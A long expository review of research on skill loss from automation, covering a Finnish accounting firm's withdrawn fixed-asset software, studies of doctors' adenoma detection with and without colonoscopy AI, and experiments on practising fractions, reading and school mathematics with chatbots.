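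Part of the job was fixed asset accounting, which means tracking the value of buildings, machines and vehicles as they age. A company spreads the cost of a machine over the years it is in use, and in Finland it may record different amounts in its own accounts and on its tax return. If it writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts but only €7,000 for tax, the two records differ by €15,000 after five years. The source of that gap is hard to find if nobody has kept track. The law changes often and offers little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly by doing the work.

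AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand until 2008, when the firm bought a specialised program to save them time. The program followed fixed rules and did not use AI. Accountants entered an asset's cost and how to depreciate it. The program calculated the amounts, reconciled the accounts with the tax records and filled in a copy of the tax office's form. If the tax office had a question, the program's report often already contained the answer.

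In 2015 managers dropped the program because they wanted all accounting on one standard system, which they expected to be more efficient. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to Excel. One of them recalled talk of a "luxury feature" that the firm had decided not to buy, which turned out to be the function that allocated the differences between accounts and tax. The accountants had not asked for it because some of them didn't know that these differences had to be allocated or that the old program had been doing it.

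Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had allocated the differences since the change. AccComp had to call in the old program's supplier to trace the errors and produce correct tax reports.

### Whose skills were missing

The researchers came across the problem by chance. In November 2016 they were interviewing 13 AccComp employees about automation in general when three accountants said they were struggling with fixed assets. By September 2020 the researchers had held 25 interviews with 16 people, including two from the supplier and one from the national association of accounting firms. Only four of the 16 had experienced the loss of skill themselves.

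Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years, and John, the team leader, knew the work well before the program arrived. Amy had never done it without the program, so hers is a case of never-skilling. Mary had experience with standard cases but had not mastered the finer points. The researchers count all four cases as skill erosion, but only Sue and John clearly had the full skill to lose.

Nobody tested the accountants before 2008, in 2015 or afterwards. The evidence that they lost skills consists of their own and their managers' recollections and the errors in the accounts. For colonoscopy, by contrast, researchers have measured unaided performance. The two reports differ on how long the firm used the software. The first says more than a decade, a figure that Lenharo (2026) repeats in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, while the later analysis says 2008–2015.

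The errors also had other causes. Tax rules changed during those seven years, so even an accountant who had forgotten nothing would have been out of date. The firm also bought a new system without a full list of what the old one did, which can cause trouble even when staff are highly skilled.

The researchers followed up this case because the skills had gone missing. Firms that withdraw software without trouble are less likely to attract such a study, so the case shows that skills can go missing but not how often they do. The earlier research on business software reviewed in the 2018 report is mixed. Some studies found that auditors who used computerised decision aids for years knew less, while another found that company-wide planning software did not reduce employees' skills.

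### How reliance, inattention and lost skill reinforce each other

To explain the loss, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues adapt a pattern from management theory called "shifting the burden", in which a quick fix makes a lasting solution harder to keep up. Their example is a tired person who drinks coffee instead of sleeping better. At AccComp the burden was a slow and difficult task. Accountants could make it easier gradually, by working attentively and getting better at it, or at once, by handing it to the program. The researchers think the second choice can reinforce itself:

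1. The program makes the task easy, so the accountants rely on it.
2. Nothing goes wrong, and they become complacent.
3. They pay less attention to the work.
4. They forget what they knew and don't learn new rules.
5. The task would now be harder to do by hand than before, so they have more reason to rely on the program.

The third step covers several kinds of attention that the work had required:

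| What the work required | What accountants did once they had the program | What was missing in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Following how the figures were calculated | Rarely opened the built-in explanations, one keypress away | Some did not know that anyone had to allocate the differences |
| Keeping up with tax law | Paid little attention in training, because the supplier updated the program | They struggled to interpret the rules in complex cases |
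| Checking reports before sending them | Sent them unchecked and pasted in the program's answers to the tax office | They were unsure whether their figures were correct |

Amy said she tuned out in training sessions because everything was already "thought out behind the software". When Carol, the department head, asked an accountant where some figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report.

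The study also describes a second loop, which runs through the firm's managers. The program saved time and improved the firm's performance, so managers saw no reason to insist on training, and the accountants paid even less attention. AccComp appointed one accountant to attend outside courses and teach the others, but the others did not have to attend those courses, and nobody assessed what they knew. The appointed accountant disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards, taking much of the remaining knowledge along.

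The interviews support the early steps of the first loop well, because several people independently described trusting the program and no longer thinking about its results. The last step has weaker support, because the program did nearly everything from the start, so reliance had little room to grow, and nobody could feel the task becoming harder while the program was doing it. A simpler explanation for most of what happened is that the accountants' skill faded because they stopped practising.

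The loop fits better with what happened after 2015, when the accountants pleaded with managers to automate the task again. But they had always found the work tedious and might have asked anyway. Four practitioners at two other accounting companies recognised the problem when the researchers showed them the model. This suggests that people in the field find the model plausible, but it does not test whether each step causes the next.

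### Why neither staff nor managers noticed

Nobody needed the missing skill while the program was running. Neither the tax office nor the auditors complained about the reports, and the tax office had fewer questions than before. People in the flight simulator experiments became complacent and missed a machine's failures, but the program at AccComp hardly ever failed.

By Dell'Acqua's payoff argument, each accountant even had good reason to stop checking, since a check would almost never have found a mistake. But that argument includes only one benefit of checking, which is catching mistakes. Checking correct reports would also have kept the accountant in practice, a benefit that is easy to overlook because it appears only when the program is gone.

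AccComp judged the program by the time it saved, and by that measure it succeeded. Rinta-Kahila (2024) writes in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the gains in efficiency overshadowed "abstract concerns about expertise" until the problems began. Managers also withdrew the program for efficiency, without realising how much the accountants depended on it.

The software may still have saved the firm time overall. Neither report gives the hours it saved or the hours the accountants spent relearning the work. If five accountants had each saved two hours a week, they would have saved more than 3,000 hours over seven years, which could easily exceed the time spent relearning. Their manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks the team was unprepared because it had become complacent. But total hours don't show that the firm saved a little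 time each week, then had to relearn a difficult task while clients were asking whether they could trust its figures.

### How the accountants relearned the work

AccComp still had some of its knowledge. Carol was highly proficient in fixed asset accounting, John understood it, and the supplier's consultants could handle the hardest cases. The accountants could still open old client records in the program. They copied its completed tax forms into Excel and tried to work out how it had calculated each figure. This was enough to solve some of the simpler cases. They also studied the program's manual and the tax rules.

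The accountants also discussed problems together, asked people in other departments how to interpret tax law, and wrote manuals so that the next person would not have to start from nothing. The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent staff to Chamber of Commerce courses, and this time managers made attendance compulsory. The people interviewed said that skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the software was withdrawn. Mary said that she no longer had to check the instructions all the time.

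The interviews do not show how much colleagues contributed to this recovery, because the courses, the consultants and daily practice all helped at the same time. The firm still needed the supplier, probably because colleagues who have all forgotten the same rule cannot remind each other of it. Carol later had team members help each other first and turn to the team leader only if they were stuck.

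The case also bears on whether automation reduces contact between people. While the program worked, the accountants had little reason to talk to the tax office. After its withdrawal, they exchanged more information with each other, but only because they were struggling, and Sue disliked spending most of her time on fixed assets.

A recovery like this may depend on how much knowledge is left. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model which assumes that people need some existing ability to learn more. If so, an organisation whose ability falls below a certain level may find the loss very hard to reverse. The model predicts that doing 20% of tasks without AI would preserve most of people's ability, but this figure comes from the model's assumptions, not a trial. AccComp evidently stayed above any such level, helped by a supplier willing to sell its expertise.

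### When a lost skill is no loss

People sensibly let many skills go. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give cursive handwriting and changing gears by hand as examples, and point out that maintaining a useless skill takes time from learning a useful one. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a philosophy paper, says that relying on a pocket calculator is fine, but argues that people should avoid deskilling in what it calls fundamental skills.

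Not everyone needs every skill. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues in *The Age of De-Skilling* (2025) that human ability lies partly in networks of people, and that no one person knows how to make a pencil, for example. By the same reasoning, a firm can leave fixed-asset accounting to a specialist supplier. AccComp's manager also had a commercial reason to automate, since profit margins in outsourced accounting are thin and the manual work takes a lot of time.

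*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) considers a related reply, that lost skills will matter less as machines become more reliable. Better reliability would not have helped AccComp, because the program hardly ever failed. The firm lost it because managers switched it off. A firm can also lose a tool because the supplier closes, raises its prices or changes the product.

AccComp's skill would have been obsolete if no one still had to do the work, or answer for it, without the program. In 2015 someone clearly did, because the firm was still selling the service and its new system could not do the work. Accountants can also be legally responsible for the tax reports they prepare, with penalties that range from extra tax for the company to, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant.

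If AccComp had kept the program, its staff might well never have needed to calculate depreciation by hand again, but they would still have needed to know what a correct tax report must contain. Without that knowledge, they could not have told whether a report was complete or what a replacement program had to do. In an interview with Athow (2025), *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating…*, Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, makes the broader point that people gain insight into a process partly by working through its tedious details.

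A firm may also foresee the loss of skills and accept it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that weighs the cost of keeping staff in practice against the cost of errors. In its numerical illustration, an organisation with a very good automated checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because routine practice is no longer worth paying for. With a weaker checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. The better checker still lowers the total expected cost of practice and errors, but the organisation may be unable to do what its clients or regulators expect during a breakdown.

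Retraining after a breakdown helps only if the organisation can wait for it. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, new training takes four periods to become effective and 10% of existing skill fades in each period. Staff then have to start with about 37% more skill than the minimum (1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.37) to stay above it until the training takes effect. AccComp took about two years to show clear improvement, but its clients needed correct tax reports straight away.

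Firms also have a reason to spend too little on such a reserve. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) note in *Managing the Human Fallback* that employees can take their skills to another employer, so a firm that pays to maintain those skills may not get the full benefit. In their model, this reduces investment unless workers care strongly about what they learn, in which case a firm can attract them by offering jobs that build skills. AccComp had concentrated its training on one person, who then left. Training several people would have cost more, but the firm would have lost less when one of them resigned.

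## Colonoscopy: detection without AI after months of using it

Colonoscopy provides better evidence about skill loss than the Finnish accounting case, because clinics record what each doctor finds. Nobody tested the accountants before their software arrived, so we can't tell how much skill they lost. After doctors at four Polish centres started using AI on some days, they found fewer precancerous growths than before on the days they worked without it. Studies in Japan and Norway found no such decline.

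### What doctors look for and what the software marks

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the colon and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube back. The doctor mainly looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and can usually remove them during the examination.

The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer or die of it, so the rate is a common measure of quality. But a patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one, and a doctor who sees mostly young patients will have a low rate no matter how carefully they look.

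Even good doctors miss some adenomas. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, cite an estimate that a single colonoscopy misses about 26% of them. Some never come into view, and others appear on the screen but the doctor does not recognise them.

Detection software helps only with the second problem. It analyses the video during the examination and draws a green box around anything that looks like a polyp (any growth on the lining, whether or not it is an adenoma). The doctor then decides whether each box marks a real growth, and many do not. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that counted 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy, most of them very brief.

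### Fewer adenomas at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. Their centres installed detection software in November and December 2021 for a trial. After that, the software started automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

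The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, from about three months before the software arrived and three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after installation, while doctors were getting used to the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is:

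√(0.284 × 0.716 / 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 / 648) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. However, this calculation treats the procedures as independent, even though the same 19 doctors did all of them.

The researchers also adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, such as bleeding, and for differences between doctors. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), so the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced. This figure slightly overstates the change, since the detection rate itself fell by about 21%.

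Detection fell at every centre, but by very different amounts. Each later count in the table is the centre's published total minus its earlier count.

| Centre | Before AI arrived | After, on days without AI | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
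| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, where a centre that did well partly by luck returns to its usual level. That could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it explains the overall fall only if the centres as a group had been lucky in the first period.

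The fall also varied among doctors. The five women's combined rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be chance. The doctors averaged only 76 procedures each across both periods. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist who was not involved in the study, told GI & Hepatology News that his own rate might vary by 8% or more by chance in a dataset that small.

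### What else changed that winter

Patients in the later period were slightly younger than those in the earlier period (median age 59 vs 62), and a larger share were men (45% vs 38%). Younger patients have fewer adenomas and men have more, so the age difference would lower the detection rate and the sex difference would raise it.

Neither change is large enough to explain the result. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to lower the overall rate by six points, the share of patients in the older group would have had to fall by nearly 30 percentage points, but a three-year shift in the median suggests a much smaller drop. The odds ratio was also almost the same before adjustment (0.70) as after it.

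Patients may still have differed in unrecorded ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres could then take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Patients who had been waiting may have had fewer adenomas than earlier patients. The researchers could not check this well, because the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

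Results from days with AI give some support to this explanation. Doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%) on those days, also less than the 28.4% from before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by about eight percentage points, so if the later patients had been like the earlier ones, doctors with AI should have found more adenomas than before. But the shortfall could be due to chance, or the doctors may have become less attentive on all days, with the software only partly making up for it.

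From the same figures, Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that AI looks good in randomized trials partly because the doctors also use it, which makes them worse at the comparison procedures done without it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI.

Zhou also criticises the lack of data on withdrawal time, which is how long doctors spend inspecting the colon while pulling the tube back. Doctors who hurry tend to find less. If the Polish doctors sped up because of the extra patients, AI may have had nothing to do with the fall in detection, but if they did so because they had got used to the software's help, their haste would be part of AI's effect.

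The study's other measures did not clearly fall:

| Measure without AI | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | Possibly lower (p = 0.07) |
| Adenomas per patient who had any | 1.91 | 1.92 | No clear change |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | No clear change |
| Patients with cancer | 6 of 795 | 8 of 648 | No clear change |

Doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, which is reassuring because these are the most likely to become cancer. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the margin of error includes a rise or fall of about half. The doctors may have missed mainly small adenomas, or the study may have been too small to detect a decline in the more dangerous ones.

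Budzyń and colleagues kept the periods short so that the doctors' skills would not change much for other reasons. That is reasonable for doctors with decades of experience, but it also makes it less likely that they lost much of their skill because of AI. By a rough count, the average doctor had done only 40 to 60 diagnostic colonoscopies with AI by the end of the study. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

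### What the researchers told their critics

The journal published letters about the study in December 2025. In one of them, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job when software reliably does one part. For example, doctors might spend less effort scanning the screen and more exposing every fold of the colon. Van de Sande and colleagues considered this shift dangerous only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the software is off or wrong.

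In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov pointed out that the study did not count sessile serrated lesions, growths that can also lead to cancer and look quite different from ordinary adenomas. They worried that doctors who use AI learn to look for the software's marks instead of for polyps.

In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the decline might be larger for serrated lesions, which take more mental effort to find, but said that trials would have to test this. They described their study as a way to generate hypotheses, not a definitive result, and called for trials that control for changes over time. They noted that many observational studies, unlike the randomized trials, have found no benefit from AI. The reply does not discuss patient mix or withdrawal times, although the original paper lists both as limitations.

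Sánchez similarly treats the Polish result as a signal from a single before-and-after study that cannot establish how large or lasting the effect is.

### Three years at a Japanese centre

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had AI detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. Doctors worked in both kinds of room, so they kept doing some colonoscopies without AI.

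The researchers started with 18,962 patients and excluded 13,245, including people with known polyps, emergency cases and anyone examined by a novice. They then matched similar patients from the two kinds of room, leaving 2,356 in each group. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors performed these procedures.

Okumura and colleagues divided the doctors into two groups, using a detection rate of 25% before the software arrived as the cutoff. They tracked each group with a cumulative sum, a running total that moves up or down after each procedure depending on whether the doctor found an adenoma. On procedures without AI, the group with high initial rates continued to improve, and the group with low initial rates showed no significant change. The researchers concluded that detection without AI had not declined.

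The high detectors improved even though regression to the mean would have pulled their rates down. But every doctor had access to AI, so the study cannot show how they would have developed without it. Three more years of experience might have raised their detection enough to hide a modest loss of skill from using AI. The matching made patients examined with AI similar to those examined without it, but did not necessarily make patients in 2021 similar to those in 2023. The 53 doctors also averaged only 44 analysed procedures each without AI, or about 15 a year.

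### The letters about cancers in the Japanese study

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noted that doctors in the Japanese study found more large adenomas and more cancers without AI than with it. They suggested that the software's boxes draw attention to trivial growths, causing doctors to overlook dangerous ones.

Okumura and colleagues answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers found without AI and 16 with it. The cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, a size doctors can see with little need for software. The researchers therefore thought it more likely that the patients examined without AI happened to have more cancers. They also suggested that doctors might have learned something from the software that helped them when they worked without it.

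The reply gives cancer rates of 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it, and rates of 4.6% and 3.0% for high-grade adenomas, which have the most abnormal cells. The rates without AI do not match the counts. Each group had 2,356 patients, so the 31 cancers and 79 high-grade adenomas found without AI would be 1.3% and 3.4%. The 72 high-grade adenomas found with AI would be 3.1%. The published percentages are probably shares of all the growths doctors found. If so, software that helps doctors find many tiny adenomas would lower the percentage of serious ones even if doctors found just as many of them.

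The difference in high-grade adenomas almost disappears when they are counted per patient. The difference in cancers remains, but a simple test gives p ≈ 0.03 instead of the published 0.001. In any case, Henry and East's objection concerns what doctors overlook while AI is on, not the finding that their detection without AI did not decline.

### Norwegian doctors who stopped using AI

In the Polish and Japanese studies, doctors were still using AI on some procedures when researchers measured their performance without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian study in which researchers removed AI completely. Thirteen doctors aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies before AI, 100 with it and 100 after its removal. The researchers measured how often they found a polyp of at least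 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

Neither group's detection rate clearly rose or fell after using AI. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely but a smaller one is quite possible. The result for the less experienced doctors is less certain, because three of them did 25 or fewer procedures after using AI. The study would also have missed a decline in finding adenomas smaller than 5 millimetres.

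The three studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | On some days for about three months | In half of the rooms for three years | For about 100 or more procedures, then removed |
| Doctors | 19, all very experienced | 53, no novices | 7 less experienced, 6 experienced |
| Patients | Diagnostic cases, with more from waiting lists after AI arrived | About a quarter of the original patients, after exclusions and matching | Routine cases, including inflammatory bowel disease |
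| Detection without AI | Fell | Held steady or improved | No clear change |

Doctors may do worse in the first few months with AI and then adapt. The Japanese study looked at the trend over three years and could have missed a short dip. Alternatively, the Polish fall may have come from that winter's patients, and AI may have had little effect on skill anywhere. The Polish study is the weakest of the three on this point because the screening programme stopped partway through.

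Barkun and colleagues' interviews with 13 Canadian doctors add another reason for doubt. Doctors early in their careers responded to almost every box the software drew. Those in mid-career treated it as a safety net, and most of those late in their careers had stopped using it because the alarms distracted them. If Polish doctors with nearly 28 years' experience also found the alarms distracting, they probably did not rely on the software enough to lose skills to it. But 13 interviews are weak evidence, and the software in Poland switched itself on, so doctors there could not avoid it as easily.

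The little evidence available suggests that training with AI may improve doctors' later detection without it, although trainees might be expected to be more vulnerable to losing skill. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training were done without AI. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of these patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also seemed to inspect the colon for about a minute longer, perhaps because they had learned to look more carefully from the boxes the AI drew on the screen. With three doctors in each group, one unusually good or bad doctor could account for much of the gap.

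### More adenomas with AI switched on

A randomized study of about 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Affairs health system found that AI helped doctors while they had it (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*). Randomly selected facilities received detection software between October 2022 and February 2023.

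| Facilities | Detection rate before | Detection rate after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 with AI | 50.7% | 54.9% | +4.2 |
| 97 without AI | 51.8% | 51.1% | −0.7 |

GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that doctors improved regardless of their starting adenoma detection rate. Among those who started below 40%, 55% reached that rate at facilities with AI, compared with 20% at facilities without it. The software did not significantly change how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, and it did not help them find more serrated lesions or cancers.

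This study cannot show whether doctors lost any skill, because it measured the doctor and the software together. Suppose a doctor's unaided detection rate fell from 51% to 45% while the software added ten points. The hospital would record an improvement to 55%, and nobody would notice the loss until the software failed. The researchers also didn't know which procedures doctors had done with the software on, so they couldn't pick out those done without it. They state that deskilling is still an open question.

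*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that an editorial published with the study raised the same concern about trainees, who might learn to depend on the software and never discover their own limits. About a quarter of the 124 doctors who answered a survey also worried about relying on it too much. Veterans Affairs has since decided to buy the software for all its facilities, so it will soon have no doctors working without AI for comparison.

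HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* describes an even larger analysis, of more than 3 million colonoscopies, which found higher detection in 2022–2025, when hospitals were adopting AI, than in 2015–2019. Other changes in colonoscopy between those periods may have contributed to the difference, and the analysis does not show how well doctors detect adenomas without AI either.

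### Lost ability or lower vigilance

Even if AI did cause the fall in detection in Poland, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They may instead have become less vigilant, having got used to a machine that points out adenomas, and so look less carefully when it is off. Bhuta compares this to a driver who pays less attention in a car that can drive itself. Less vigilant doctors could still find the adenomas if they tried, whereas doctors who had lost ability would miss them even when trying hard, because they would no longer recognise faint ones or search the colon as skilfully.

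Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the AI software was on. This is evidence that attention changes while people use AI, but it doesn't show whether they return to their old way of looking when the software is off.

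The short exposure in Poland also fits lower vigilance better than lost ability, since attention can change within weeks. So does the Norwegian result. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after doctors stop using AI. But the Japanese doctors also switched between rooms with and without AI, and their detection did not fall, which suggests that switching does not reliably make doctors less vigilant.

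To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test the same doctors both in ordinary work and when they are trying their best. They could measure every doctor's unaided detection, then randomly assign centres to use AI or go without it for six months. The centres without AI would show how much detection changes for other reasons, such as the season or a suspended screening programme.

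Then the researchers would switch the software off everywhere and measure detection in routine colonoscopies and in an announced test on recorded colonoscopies with known adenomas, where the doctors' only task is to look. People in the flight simulator experiments caught failures well under such conditions but often missed them during other work.

| Routine detection without AI | Announced test | Likely explanation |
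|---|---|---|
| Worse than the comparison group | Worse | Lost ability |
| Worse than the comparison group | Equally good | Lower vigilance |
| Equally good | Equally good | No detectable loss |

Recordings test whether doctors recognise adenomas, but not whether they still handle the colonoscope well enough to bring adenomas into view. A tandem colonoscopy, in which a second examination follows immediately in the same patient, would test both skills. It reveals what the first doctor missed, so a change in the mix of patients affects the result much less. The researchers could also announce only some of the second examinations in advance, to see how much doctors improve when they know someone will check.

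Such a trial would need roughly 3,400 routine colonoscopies in each group to detect a fall from 28.4% to 25.4%, half the size of the Polish one, and more once the calculation accounts for each doctor doing many of them. Researchers would also have to analyze the first weeks without AI separately, because an average over several months could hide a loss that doctors quickly recover from.

The remedy for missed adenomas depends on why doctors miss them. If doctors are less vigilant, showing them their own detection rates on days without AI might be enough. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track these rates separately from the rates with AI. If doctors have lost ability, they would need regular practice with the software off, and hospitals would lose some of its benefit on those days.

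## Practice with AI, then work without it

Researchers can randomly choose who practises with AI and then test everyone without it. This avoids the changes in patients and workload that complicated the colonoscopy studies. In some of these experiments, people who practised fractions or school mathematics with a chatbot did worse afterwards than people who practised without one. In others, people who used AI to practise writing cover letters or study a new topic did better.

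### Fractions and reading

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. About half, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given GPT-5 every solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right one at once. After the 12th problem, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three alone. Pay did not depend on the answers, and people could skip any problem.

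People who had used the sidebar solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who never had it. The sidebar users also skipped more of these problems, which the researchers treat as a sign of giving up.

However, the two groups were no longer comparable by then. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, because someone who could not do fractions would probably fall short when working alone but could reach three by copying from the chatbot.

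The exclusions could account for the whole gap. If the excluded people would all have solved none of the last three problems, including them lowers the score without AI to 0.74 × 120 ÷ 163, or about 54%, and the score with AI to 0.57 × 185 ÷ 191, or about 55%. This assumption is extreme, since some of them would surely have solved something, but it means the first experiment cannot establish that AI did harm.

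The second experiment, with 667 people, corrected the problem. Everyone first solved three easy problems without AI, and the researchers used only these and an attention check to decide whom to exclude. They excluded about 12% of the people with AI and 13% of those without. People without AI also had a sidebar. It showed worked examples they had already seen, and it disappeared before the test.

| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
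|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, corrected version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the corrected experiment, the gap in fraction problems solved shrank to about a third of its original size. The remaining gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), but its true size could be from about 1 to 12 percentage points. The difference in skipping could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24), so the experiment gives little support to the claim that AI made people give up on fractions.

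One of the three test problems was also identical to a practice problem. People without AI had worked it out by hand a few minutes earlier, so some of their advantage may come from remembering it.

In the reading experiment, 201 people answered questions like those on the SAT, an American college admissions test. Each question asked how the writer of one short text would respond to another text. People answered five questions with or without AI, then three more without it. Both gaps were clear in this experiment. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time.

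The people who had used AI probably made less effort, since adults do not forget how to read in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that unaided work feels slower and harder after a run of instant answers. Annoyance at losing the chatbot could also have reduced effort, and people on fixed pay earned the same if they rushed. Because the test came immediately, nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

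### Asking for answers or for hints

After the corrected fractions experiment, people with AI reported how they had used it.

| Reported use of AI | People | Solved on the test | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so the results don't establish that asking for hints is harmless or that asking for answers is harmful. Those who ignored the chatbot solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% for people who never had it, although both groups worked under nearly the same conditions. The chatbot can hardly have caused that difference. People who ignored it were probably already better at fractions or more determined, and people who asked for answers may likewise have been weaker or less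 interested. All four groups did about equally well on the three problems at the start, but problems that easy can fail to reveal differences in ability.

### A chatbot in mathematics lessons

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared answers with hints more rigorously, by randomly assigning school classes to different chatbots. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

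Some classes practised with books and notes only. Others also had an open chatbot based on GPT-4, which usually gave the solution when a student asked for it. The remaining classes had a guided tutor based on the same model. Its instructions were to give hints but never the full answer, and they included the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem.

The table adds Bastani and colleagues' estimated effects to the average scores of students without a chatbot.

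| Students practised with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Open chatbot | 42% (48% higher) | 27% (17% lower) |
| Guided tutor | 65% (127% higher) | 32% (no clear change) |

The 17% loss with the open chatbot is about five percentage points, with a margin of error from about one point to ten. For the guided tutor, the margin runs from three points lower to two points higher, so an average loss as large as the open chatbot's is unlikely.

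Students most often asked the open chatbot for the answer. When Bastani and colleagues did the same ten times for each practice problem, the chatbot was right only 51% of the time. Its wrong answers lowered students' practice scores, as expected if students were copying. But students did not do noticeably worse on an exam problem when the chatbot had often used faulty reasoning on the matching practice problem. If they had studied its solutions, they should have learned some of its faulty methods. The researchers conclude that most of the harm came from copying without thinking.

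Practice scores counted towards students' final grades, which gave them a good reason to copy. Unlike the open chatbot, the guided tutor had the right solutions and withheld them from students, and the trial cannot show which of these two differences prevented the loss.
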